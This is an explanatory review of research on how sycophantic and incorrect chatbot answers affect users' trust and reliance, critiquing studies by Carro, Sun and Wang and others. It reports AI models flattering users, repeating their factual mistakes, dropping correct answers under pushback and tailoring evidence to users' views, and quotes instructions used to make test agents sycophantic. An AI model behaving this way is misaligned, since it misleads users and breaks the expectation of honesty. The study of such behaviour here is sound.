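# How sycophantic and incorrect AI answers affect users' trust

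## What are calibrated trust and sycophancy?

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or merits support. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, show it by repeating a user's mistakes, dropping correct answers when a user objects, and praising weak work. Researchers want to know how such answers affect people's trust in chatbots, and whether that trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the chatbots are.

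*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of sycophancy. A user shows a chatbot John Donne's poem "Song", attributes it to Sylvia Plath and asks for an analysis. The chatbot treats Plath as the poet in its analysis, even though it names Donne when a user simply asks who wrote the poem. The researchers wrote 300 such prompts about 15 famous poems, after checking that each assistant could attribute the poems correctly. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without comment.

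The chatbot has the right information, since it can name Donne, but its agreement is poor evidence because it would probably have agreed if the user had named some other poet. Only a user who already knows who wrote the poem can see this. Someone who sincerely believes Plath wrote it sees a fluent analysis that confirms the belief, and may come away trusting the chatbot more.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

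Trust is an attitude, the user's sense that they can depend on a system. Reliance is behaviour, such as consulting the chatbot or adopting its answer. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and concerns how well it performs the task at hand. A person may trust a chatbot that performs badly, or follow the advice of one they don't much trust because nothing else is available.

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on research into autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review borrows from social psychology the idea that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention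 leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so factors such as workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own ability can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

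On this account, whether a fall in trust is good or bad depends on how the user's trust before and after compares with the system's actual accuracy. Suppose a student believes that a chatbot gets 95 of every 100 history questions right, when the true figure is 80. If a bad answer lowers the student's estimate to 80, their judgement has improved. If it lowers the estimate to 40, the student has gone from trusting the chatbot too much to trusting it too little. When an experimenter reports only that trust rose or fell, readers cannot tell whether users' judgement improved.

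Lee and See add two requirements beyond matching the average. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. Specificity matters a good deal for sycophancy. The chatbot in the Donne example is reliable when the user asks an open question and unreliable when the user supplies a wrong answer first, so a well-calibrated user would trust it more in the first case.

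Trusting people are not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See review, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. One possible explanation, which they say needs more study, is that trusting people adjust better to what a system can and cannot do.

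### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is easier to count than trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Over-reliance, in their usage, means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Each becomes a rate when one divides by the number of chances to make that mistake:

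- over-reliance rate = wrong answers the user accepts ÷ all wrong answers the AI gives
- under-reliance rate = right answers the user rejects ÷ all right answers the AI gives

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The user's under-reliance rate is 5%, because they rejected 4 of the 80 right answers. Their over-reliance rate is 75%, because they accepted 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Measuring only how often the user accepts right answers would make them look competent and hide their over-reliance.

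We can compare this user with two others. We assume that every question has only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| User in the example | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 5% | 75% | 81 |
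| Accepts 80% at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% | 80% | 68 |

In the example, the user who exercises this judgement gets only one more correct answer than someone who never questions the AI. The third user accepts exactly 80 answers from an AI that gets exactly 80 right, so their overall acceptance rate matches its accuracy, yet they do worst of the three. Knowing how often an AI errs helps users little unless they also have some idea of when it errs.

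In many experiments, the user answers first and then sees the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for this design. If the user starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the user starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the original answer is incorrect self-reliance.

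All four outcomes require the user and the AI to disagree, so they don't cover cases where a sycophantic chatbot endorses a user's mistake. The simple over-reliance rate does count these cases, because the user accepted a wrong answer, but the user would have been wrong without the chatbot too. To measure the effect of losing a correction, an experimenter has to compare these users with others whose chatbot did not endorse the mistake.

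### Kinds of sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is agreeing with a claim that can be checked and is wrong, as with the Plath attribution. Opinion sycophancy is siding with the user's stated view on a question without a checkable answer, such as a political or philosophical dispute. When a model changes the position it presents to match the user's, this is called stance adaptation. Social sycophancy is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, for instance by telling someone who has described treating a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. Complimentary demeanor, a warm and praising manner of speaking, is separate from these because a model can deliver a blunt correction warmly.

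Researchers test for factual, opinion and social sycophancy in different ways. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran one benchmark for each on the same models. The factual test, SycEval, asks mathematical and medical questions, challenges the model's answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and counts how often the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the opinion test, a made-up user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The social test, ELEPHANT, gives the model requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, and checks whether it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable description of events.

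The same model can rank very differently on different tests of sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval but the least in ELEPHANT. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or character. They also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy but were divided over softened feedback and a reassuring tone. We can therefore learn little from an experiment on flattery alone about how trust changes when a chatbot repeats a factual error.

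A model that agrees with a user by confirming a true claim is accurate, and one that acknowledges a user's grief may be responding appropriately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Sycophantic errors also differ from hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces without anyone prompting them. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe a hallucination as a breakdown of information and sycophancy as an orientation towards pleasing the user, and they note that a sycophantic response may be factually accurate. One can usually tell the two kinds of error apart by keeping the question fixed and changing what the user says about it. If the error changes to match the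 user's view, it is probably sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's tentative suggestion of an incorrect answer to general-knowledge questions, the accuracy of one model, Meta's LLaMA 2, fell by as much as 27%.

This difference affects how much evidence a chatbot's agreement provides. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a poem is by Donne and asks a chatbot to confirm that it is. If the chatbot confirms 95% of correct suggestions and 10% of incorrect ones, its confirmation justifies raising the user's confidence to about 90%. If it instead confirms 60% of incorrect suggestions, its confirmation justifies only about 61% confidence, even though it still confirms 95% of correct ones. Sycophantic errors also occur where the user is already mistaken and has the least reason to check again, whereas ordinary errors are scattered across topics.

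### Where sycophancy comes from, and how common it is

The best-known explanation for sycophancy is training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the response they prefer from a pair. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly. If raters favour agreement even slightly, the preference model can learn to score it highly, and the chatbot can then learn to agree. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made a response more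 likely to be chosen. They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot released in 2023, on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

Such a bias does not necessarily make the finished chatbot more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training mathematically and concludes that it increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring responses the model could already produce. Newer evidence suggests that human ratings often favour agreement only weakly. In three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two with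 how often it was the less agreeable. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in favour of agreement, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The point in training at which sycophancy appears is also evidence against human ratings as the main cause. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training began, the models had already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they showed after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Ratings may still have had an indirect effect, because, as the researchers acknowledge, larger chatbots that had been through preference training wrote much of the material used in the earlier stage. Human ratings probably contribute to sycophancy, but they look less like its only source than they did in 2023.

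*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots through the consumer websites that most people use, with material from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Averaged over four forms of social sycophancy, the rates were 57.4% for Gemini, 60.5% for DeepSeek, 63.8% for Claude and 81.6% for ChatGPT. Three of the four scored lower through the programming interfaces that researchers normally test, so much of the published research may understate how much sycophancy the public sees.

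Those figures come from deliberately difficult cases, and some of the validation they count could be seen as ordinary tact. The measured rate is lower in everyday use. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product with its own model, and it used a stricter definition of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested offered more considerations for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024.

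### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires, and the questions vary in what they cover. Lee and See draw on earlier work that divides the grounds for trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability, or competence, is whether the system can do the job. Integrity is whether it keeps to principles the user accepts, which for a chatbot mostly means honesty. Benevolence is whether its aims match the user's. Some researchers also ask about emotional attachment, meaning how close the user feels to the chatbot. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest that attachment could make users rely more on a chatbot for practical tasks as well as emotional ones, but they consider this an open question.

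A second type of measure is whether people intend to use the chatbot again or ask it about a similar problem. In Lee and See's chain, intention comes one step after trust. The third type is observed reliance, where the experimenter records whether people accept the chatbot's answer, check it elsewhere, or change their own answer. Raees and Papangelis call the trust that people report "perceived trust" and the trust that they show in their behaviour "demonstrated trust". All 22 experiments in their review measured behaviour, because this was a condition for inclusion, and 20 also used subjective measures.

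These measures can disagree even when none is faulty, partly because people have reasons besides trust for using a system. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and exploring what the system can do. A student with an essay due in an hour may rate a chatbot as mediocre and copy its answer anyway. People's confidence in their own knowledge also affects whether they follow a system's advice. Someone who doubts their knowledge of medicine may follow a chatbot they only half trust, while a doctor who thinks well of the same chatbot may overrule it.

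Questionnaires at the end of a session typically measure trust in the whole system, whereas users decide whether to rely on each answer separately. The user in the worked example could truthfully report moderate trust and still accept three-quarters of the wrong answers. Perceived trust also can't account for errors that users didn't notice.

Sycophancy adds another complication because the same response can raise some ratings and lower others. Suppose a chatbot calls a user perceptive for reading John Donne's "Song" as a Plath poem. A user who spots the error might rate the chatbot lower on competence, and lower still on honesty after realising that it could have corrected them. A user who misses the error might find it knowledgeable and pleasant. Either user might return the next day because the chatbot is quick and free. An experimenter who asked only about honesty and one who counted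 only return visits would then publish opposite findings about the same chatbot.

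## Do people stop trusting a chatbot that repeats their wrong guesses?

In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro recruited 100 people online to test how factual sycophancy affects trust. Half answered factual questions with the help of standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a custom version that Carro had instructed to agree with whatever they said, true or false. People given the sycophantic version were less likely to keep using it and following its answers, and their reported trust fell. Carro concluded that sycophancy itself reduces trust, even when users cannot check the answers. The fall in use is large, but the experiment cannot show whether people were reacting to the agreement or to the errors that came with it.

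### What Carro did and found

Each participant answered three questions on subjects such as dates, animals and countries. One sample question was which month Napoleon died in. Participants wrote down a first answer, checked it with the chatbot, and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could rely on their own knowledge instead for the other two. After every question, Carro showed the correct answer to only half of each group.

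Carro counted participants as trusting the chatbot if they asked it the question and then gave its answer as their own. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version. The difference of 36 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 21 to 51 points).

Before and after the task, participants also rated their agreement with eight statements about trust on a five-point scale. Reported trust rose among users of standard ChatGPT and fell among users of the sycophantic version, whose ratings changed by no more than one point on any statement. Carro tested the change separately in each of the four subgroups. A small p-value means that a change this large would be unlikely if trust had stayed the same.

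| Chatbot | Correct answers | Reported trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ChatGPT | Shown | Rose | 0.011 |
| Standard ChatGPT | Hidden | Rose | 0.030 |
| Sycophantic version | Shown | Fell | 0.0016 |
| Sycophantic version | Hidden | No significant change | 0.26 |

### Following a chatbot without trusting it

The argument that agreement alone reduces trust rests mainly on responses from people who used the sycophantic version and never saw a correct answer. Sixteen of them followed the chatbot on all three questions, but 15 of the 16 said afterwards that its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 explicitly blamed its tendency to agree with them.

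These participants were right to be suspicious, because a chatbot that confirms every guess provides no evidence that any of them is correct. They seem to have realized this without anyone telling them which answers were wrong.

The 16 people in Carro's experiment were evidently willing to consult a chatbot they seem to have distrusted, but we can't tell whether its replies influenced them. Following a chatbot that echoes one's guess just means keeping that guess, so a participant who typed in the question, ignored the reply and stuck with their first answer would have counted as trusting the chatbot. Most people stick with an answer that an AI has confirmed. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described set of symptoms, then heard a spoken AI recommendation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the AI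 contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed their choice.

The same problem affects the comparison between the 47 people who followed standard ChatGPT throughout and the 29 who followed the sycophantic version. Someone who followed standard ChatGPT may have given up their own guess to do so, which is good evidence of reliance, while someone who followed the sycophantic version kept their own guess. Most of the 21 people who didn't follow the sycophantic version throughout had probably stopped consulting it, since few people abandon an answer that has just been confirmed. The 36-point gap is therefore best read as a difference in willingness to consult the chatbot. The gap in dependence on its answers may well have been larger.

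Fifteen of 16 people called the chatbot unreliable, yet the questionnaire showed no significant fall in trust in their subgroup. This may be because participants first filled it in before using the custom chatbot, so they must have been rating language models they already knew. Someone could finish the task with a low opinion of this chatbot and much the same opinion of language models in general.

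Other comments fit that explanation. Most users of the sycophantic version said they would use language models again, and 38% said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or without instructions asking the model to consider their beliefs. Another 20% cited very good past experiences. In Lee and See's terms, this trust was fairly specific, because people withdrew it from one version of the chatbot and kept it for others. This was partly reasonable, but standard chatbots also repeat some of their users' mistakes.

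### Was it the agreement or the errors?

Carro hid the correct answers from half the participants to separate these two causes. If people lose trust only because they discover errors, participants who never see the correct answers should not lose it.

The questionnaire gives this conclusion little support, since trust fell significantly only where participants could see the errors. It also doesn't establish that seeing the answers mattered, because one subgroup's change can be significant and another's not even when the two changes don't differ significantly from each other. If each subgroup had 25 people and their responses varied similarly, the reported p-values imply that a direct comparison between the two sycophantic subgroups would give a p-value of about 0.10. Carro doesn't report that comparison. The paper also doesn't compare the sycophantic and standard groups directly on the questionnaire,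 which would have been a better test of its main claim.

The figures for behaviour are also inconclusive. In the hidden-answer subgroup, 16 of 25 people (64%) followed the sycophantic version throughout, compared with 13 of 25 (52%) in the subgroup that saw the answers. An experiment would need about 260 people in each subgroup to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Participants could still suspect errors when the correct answers were hidden. Carro acknowledges that some may already have known the answers. Others could have become suspicious when the chatbot warmly endorsed what they knew was a wild guess, such as one month out of twelve. The participants who complained about agreement were also complaining about accuracy. They had asked the chatbot to check their answers, and they inferred from its constant agreement that it wasn't checking. Because they lost trust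 by inferring that the chatbot was making errors, it is hard to separate the effect of sycophancy from the effect of error.

The two chatbots also differed in accuracy and tone. The sycophantic version was only as accurate as the guesses people gave it, while standard ChatGPT could correct them. Carro had told the sycophantic version to be "excessively agreeable", always offer praise and write enthusiastically, so its tone may also have put people off. Carro names this exaggeration as the study's main limitation and says subtler sycophancy is more dangerous because users may not notice it. Participants could also see that they were using a customised chatbot with a prescribed prompt, and some blamed this setup for its behaviour. People may be slower to suspect a product they chose themselves if it behaves the same way.

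Another problem is that Carro excluded 70 of 170 participants (41%). Some had not followed the instructions. Others had used the sycophantic chatbot when it malfunctioned and gave accurate answers instead of agreeing, which could happen only in the sycophantic group. The paper doesn't say how many people were excluded from each group. If the chatbot was more likely to malfunction when a guess was plainly absurd, for example, the exclusions would have removed people with absurd guesses from the sycophantic group but not from the other. The two groups would then have differed before anyone decided whether to trust the chatbot.

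### Separating agreement from error

A better experiment would cover all four combinations of agreement and accuracy:

| | Chatbot is right | Chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the user** | Confirms a correct answer | Repeats the user's mistake |
| **Disagrees with the user** | Corrects a mistake | Disputes a correct answer |

Carro's sycophantic chatbot could only agree, so the experiment did not measure how much trust a chatbot loses by wrongly contradicting someone. That comparison is needed to tell whether error alone explains the loss of trust or agreement adds to it. Agreement adds to the loss if users lose more trust in a chatbot when it repeats their mistake than when it wrongly disputes their correct answer.

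An older experiment with a simpler system measured trust in all four cases. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. Participants chose a picture, saw which one an image-recognition algorithm recommended, and chose again. After learning whether their final choice was correct, they rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The average changes in trust were:

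| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with first choice** | +1.2 | −4.2 |
| **Disagreed, and the user switched** | +1.9 | −5.0 |
| **Disagreed, and the user did not switch** | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Whether the algorithm was right or wrong changed trust by between 5 and 7 points, whereas whether it agreed or disagreed with the person changed trust by less than one point. Trust fell slightly less when the algorithm repeated a person's mistake than when it talked them out of a correct answer, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.07). A correct recommendation raised trust more when it corrected someone's mistake than when it confirmed what they already thought. But Yang, Schemanske and Searle were not studying sycophancy, and their algorithm did not adjust its recommendations to suit the user, so when it agreed with a mistake, people had no reason to suspect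 it of trying to please them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's accuracy while holding constant how often it agreed with users. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the student's answer twice and against it twice. Depending on the group, it was right in all four, in two or in none. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students in the group where it had always been right, 80% where it had been right half the time and 61% where it had always been wrong. Students also said they would be less likely to follow the inaccurate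 model's advice in a real situation, rating their likelihood at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the accurate model.

Errors can therefore reduce both trust and reliance when the amount of agreement stays the same, at least if people see the correct answers. Jones and colleagues never varied how often the model agreed, so their experiment can't show whether agreement has a separate effect.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, came closer to testing that, using computer-generated advisers shown as avatars. In two experiments, participants marked on a timeline when they thought twentieth-century events took place. One adviser usually placed its marker near the true year. The other usually placed its marker near the participant's own estimate, echoing people much as Carro's chatbot did, but without praise or enthusiasm. Participants tried both advisers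 and then chose which to consult.

The 29 people who never saw the true dates during the trial period chose the echoing adviser 51% of the time (confidence interval 39% to 64%). This is evidence against the idea that people distrust agreement itself, since they would then have clearly favored the accurate adviser. Individual choices varied widely, and some people always chose the accurate adviser while others always chose the echoing one. The 31 people who did see the true dates chose the echoing adviser 17% of the time.

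In another of these experiments, participants judged whether events happened before or after a given date, and the two advisers differed mainly in how often they agreed with the participant. People who weren't shown the correct answers picked the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time, although it was slightly less accurate (67% against 71%). Jaquiery and Yeung point out that this can be a sensible way to choose. Two people who judge independently and are usually right will tend to agree, so agreement is a sign of accuracy unless the adviser is copying.

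This may explain why Carro's participants reacted so differently. People may trust an adviser more for agreeing with them if they believe it reached its answer independently, but less once they realise it would have agreed with anything. Sycophancy was obvious in Carro's chatbot, but it isn't in a marker placed a few years from one's own estimate.

Experiments on opinions are consistent with this but can't settle it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with versions of one model that were given different instructions. People trusted the ordinary version more than one told to put accuracy before agreement. Since these topics have no correct answer, nobody could catch either version repeating a factual mistake.

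Even experts can fail to catch a mistake when an AI repeats it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) studied pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When an AI recommendation matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect called false confirmation. Users may keep trusting the AI in such cases because they see nothing wrong.

None of these experiments on factual questions combined a realistically sycophantic chatbot with all four cases. An experiment that did would need to keep the chatbot's name and tone the same, and to record separately whether people consult it and whether they change their answers. It could also vary whether the chatbot sees the user's guess before answering. Suppose two users guess correctly and receive the same confirmation, but only one had told the chatbot their guess. If the user who shared their guess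 trusts the chatbot less, the difference must come from suspicion of sycophancy, because the chatbot made no error with either user.

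## When does agreement seem sincere, and when does it seem like flattery?

Carro's sycophantic chatbot combined constant agreement with constant praise, so we can't tell which of the two made people suspicious. Sun and Wang varied them separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (posted in February 2025 and published in April 2026 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference). They concluded that agreement makes a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and so lowers trust, but makes a neutral one seem more authentic and so raises trust. Their results on authenticity support this only weakly, and their results on trust don't show that people trusted the flattering chatbot less overall.

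### Four agents discussing driverless cars

Sun and Wang had 224 adults in the United States discuss autonomous vehicles by text with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They chose the topic because opinion on it was evenly split. In a pretest, 45% of people held positive views, 40% negative and 15% neutral. Each participant was randomly given one of four agents, which all drew on the same articles about the pros and cons of driverless cars. The agents differed only in their hidden instructions, which combined one of two stances with one of two manners of speaking:

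| Feature | What the instructions told the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Adaptive stance | Start with a balanced view, then align with the user's opinions. Supply information that strengthens them, even if they are biased or uninformed. Avoid counterarguments. |
| Balanced stance | Keep the same opinions whatever the user says. Acknowledge the user's view, but always give both pros and cons. |
| Complimentary demeanor | Use warm language, show enthusiasm and ask follow-up questions. Use phrases such as "I'm so glad you brought that up". |
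| Neutral demeanor | Use detached, precise and authoritative language. Show no warmth or enthusiasm. |

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user called driverless cars too dangerous. The complimentary adaptive agent praised the user's "brilliant perspective" and said that research supported it. In another, a user was enthusiastic about the technology, and the neutral adaptive agent replied that the data supported this view and that machines react faster than people. Each agent chose evidence to suit the user. Anyone who took either answer as a fair summary of the research would be trusting it too much, however sincere it seemed.

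The complimentary balanced agent also praised users. It called a user's worry about hacking a "thoughtful point" before describing how manufacturers protect against it. The experiment therefore compares praise that comes with agreement to praise that comes with polite disagreement.

### Three routes to trust

After the conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire on three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust was how reliable and expert they found the agent. Affective trust was their emotional bond with it, measured partly by whether they would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer use it. Behavioural intention was whether they planned to use it again and recommend it. Sun and Wang proposed three ways the agent's stance and demeanor might affect these ratings.

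One mechanism is psychological reactance, the irritation and urge to argue back that people feel when someone seems to be telling them what to think. Participants rated how annoyed or angry they felt and whether they had looked for flaws in the agent's responses. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adaptive agents, which supported the participant's opinion, and 2.75 with the balanced agents, which kept raising objections to it (apparently on a seven-point scale; p = 0.004).

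Compliments also affect users through social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person instead of a machine. Participants rated the chatbots on items such as whether there was a sense of human contact. The complimentary chatbots averaged 4.10 and the neutral ones 3.56 (p = 0.01).

Sun and Wang also expected people to see an adaptive agent as less authentic and therefore trust it less. To measure perceived authenticity, they asked whether the agent's responses felt artificial, whether its messages seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending to please its users. They reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant greater authenticity. Averaged over both demeanors, adapting made no significant difference to perceived authenticity (p = 0.81).

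Sun and Wang used mediation analysis to estimate how much each route contributed. The complimentary agents scored 0.54 points higher on social presence, and each extra point of social presence went with roughly 0.3 points more cognitive trust. Mediation analysis multiplies these two numbers, which gives an estimated effect through social presence of about 0.16 points. The table gives these indirect effects with their 95% confidence intervals.

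| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting, through lower reactance | +0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | +0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Complimenting, through social presence | +0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | +0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Adapting, through authenticity | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) |

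Sun and Wang consider their hypothesis about reactance supported for trust in general, but the interval for affective trust includes zero. People who felt less irritated rated the agent as more competent and were more eager to use it again, but there is no sign that they felt closer to it.

The indirect effects are partly correlational, because only the first step in each comes from a randomised comparison. Sun and Wang randomly assigned the agents, so we can be fairly confident that adapting reduced irritation. But they did not randomly assign irritation, and participants rated it in the same questionnaire as their trust. Someone who had already decided that the agent was unreliable might have reported more irritation as a result.

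If irritation and a sense of human contact do affect how much people trust an agent, that trust may be poorly calibrated, because neither feeling is evidence of whether the agent is reliable.

### Does praise make agreement backfire?

Adapting made no overall difference to authenticity because its effects in the two demeanors pointed in opposite directions. The average ratings, out of 7, were:

| | Adaptive stance | Balanced stance | Effect of adapting |
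|---|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary demeanor** | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| **Neutral demeanor** | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

This pattern is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. The two effects differ by 0.86 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.033). But the interaction is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.02).

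There is less evidence for either effect alone. Going by the standard errors in the paper, the 0.48-point drop among complimentary agents has a p-value of about 0.09, and the 0.38-point rise among neutral agents has one of about 0.19. We can be reasonably confident that demeanor changes how people react to an adaptive agent, but much less confident that adapting makes a complimentary agent seem less authentic or a neutral one seem more so.

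The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. Sun and Wang designed it to detect a medium-sized interaction (a partial eta squared of about 0.06). If the true value is 0.02, a study of 224 people would find a significant result a little under 60% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 370 people. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, so a replication might well find a weaker interaction or none.

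The authenticity scores are also hard to interpret because the questions cover two different complaints. A neutral agent that answers every remark with another list of pros and cons may seem scripted, while a gushing agent that agrees with everything may seem insincere. Both would get low scores for authenticity, but only the second would be seen as a flatterer. Sun and Wang don't report the three questions separately, so the neutral balanced agent's low score may have little to do with sincerity.

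It is also unclear how much the agents differed in demeanor. The warmer agents scored 0.70 points higher on a seven-point friendliness scale in a pretest with 98 people, but only 0.16 points higher in the main experiment. Sun and Wang report that the 0.16-point difference was significant, but it would not be with standard errors of about 0.11 points, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. If the gap was that small, participants barely noticed the difference in demeanor that is supposed to explain the results.

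### From authenticity to trust

The reported interaction between complimentary demeanor and stance adaptation concerns authenticity. Sun and Wang used moderated mediation to test whether it extends to trust, meaning whether the effect of a complimentary demeanor on trust through authenticity changes in strength or direction when the agent also adapts its stance. For cognitive trust, the estimate was −0.16, with an interval that only just excludes zero (−0.37 to −0.01). The estimates for affective trust and intention to use again were similar, but their intervals are much narrower than their standard errors would suggest, which makes them hard to interpret.

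By a rough calculation, adapting has only a small effect on trust through authenticity. If a difference of 0.86 points in authenticity corresponds to 0.16 points of trust, each point of authenticity corresponds to about 0.19 points of trust. At that rate, the complimentary agent would lose about 0.09 points of trust by adapting, because it would seem less authentic, and the neutral agent would gain about 0.07, because it would seem more authentic.

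Adapting also raised cognitive trust by an estimated 0.25 points by making people less irritated. If that applies to complimentary agents too, the gain is larger than the loss, and people may have trusted the flattering, adaptive agent slightly more than the flattering, balanced one. But Sun and Wang estimated the routes in separate analyses and averaged the reactance result over both demeanors, so one can't simply add the numbers. They don't report a direct comparison of trust in the four agents, which would settle the question.

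*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an article from Sun's own university, the University of Florida, goes further than the data when it says that the chatbot's shifting opinions became much less noticeable without the compliments. When Sun and Wang asked participants whether the agent seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs, the adaptive agents averaged 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01, but the paper doesn't report whether that gap was smaller when the agent was neutral. Participants were not very good at telling the stances apart. Those whose agent was instructed never to change its opinions still rated it at about the midpoint of the scale.

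### Why did the agent agree?

Participants' written comments suggest that praise could make agreement seem insincere. Sun and Wang say that many people who used the complimentary adaptive agent were sceptical of it. A 24-year-old man compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and wrote that it came across as "VERY disingenuous". A 34-year-old woman complained that it agreed with everything she said without adding much information to support or counter her arguments.

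Other participants took agreement as a sign that their reasoning was good. A 26-year-old man noticed that the agent seemed to agree with him, but he doubted it was programmed to do so and thought he was simply making good points. A 22-year-old man thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its position as long as the user's arguments were valid.

These people disagreed about why the agent had agreed with them, and that reason determines whether its agreement counts as evidence. Effusive praise suggests it agreed only to please them, since people trying to please you usually compliment you too. A neutral tone removes that clue without making the agreement more informative. The neutral adaptive agent was also instructed to support biased or uninformed opinions.

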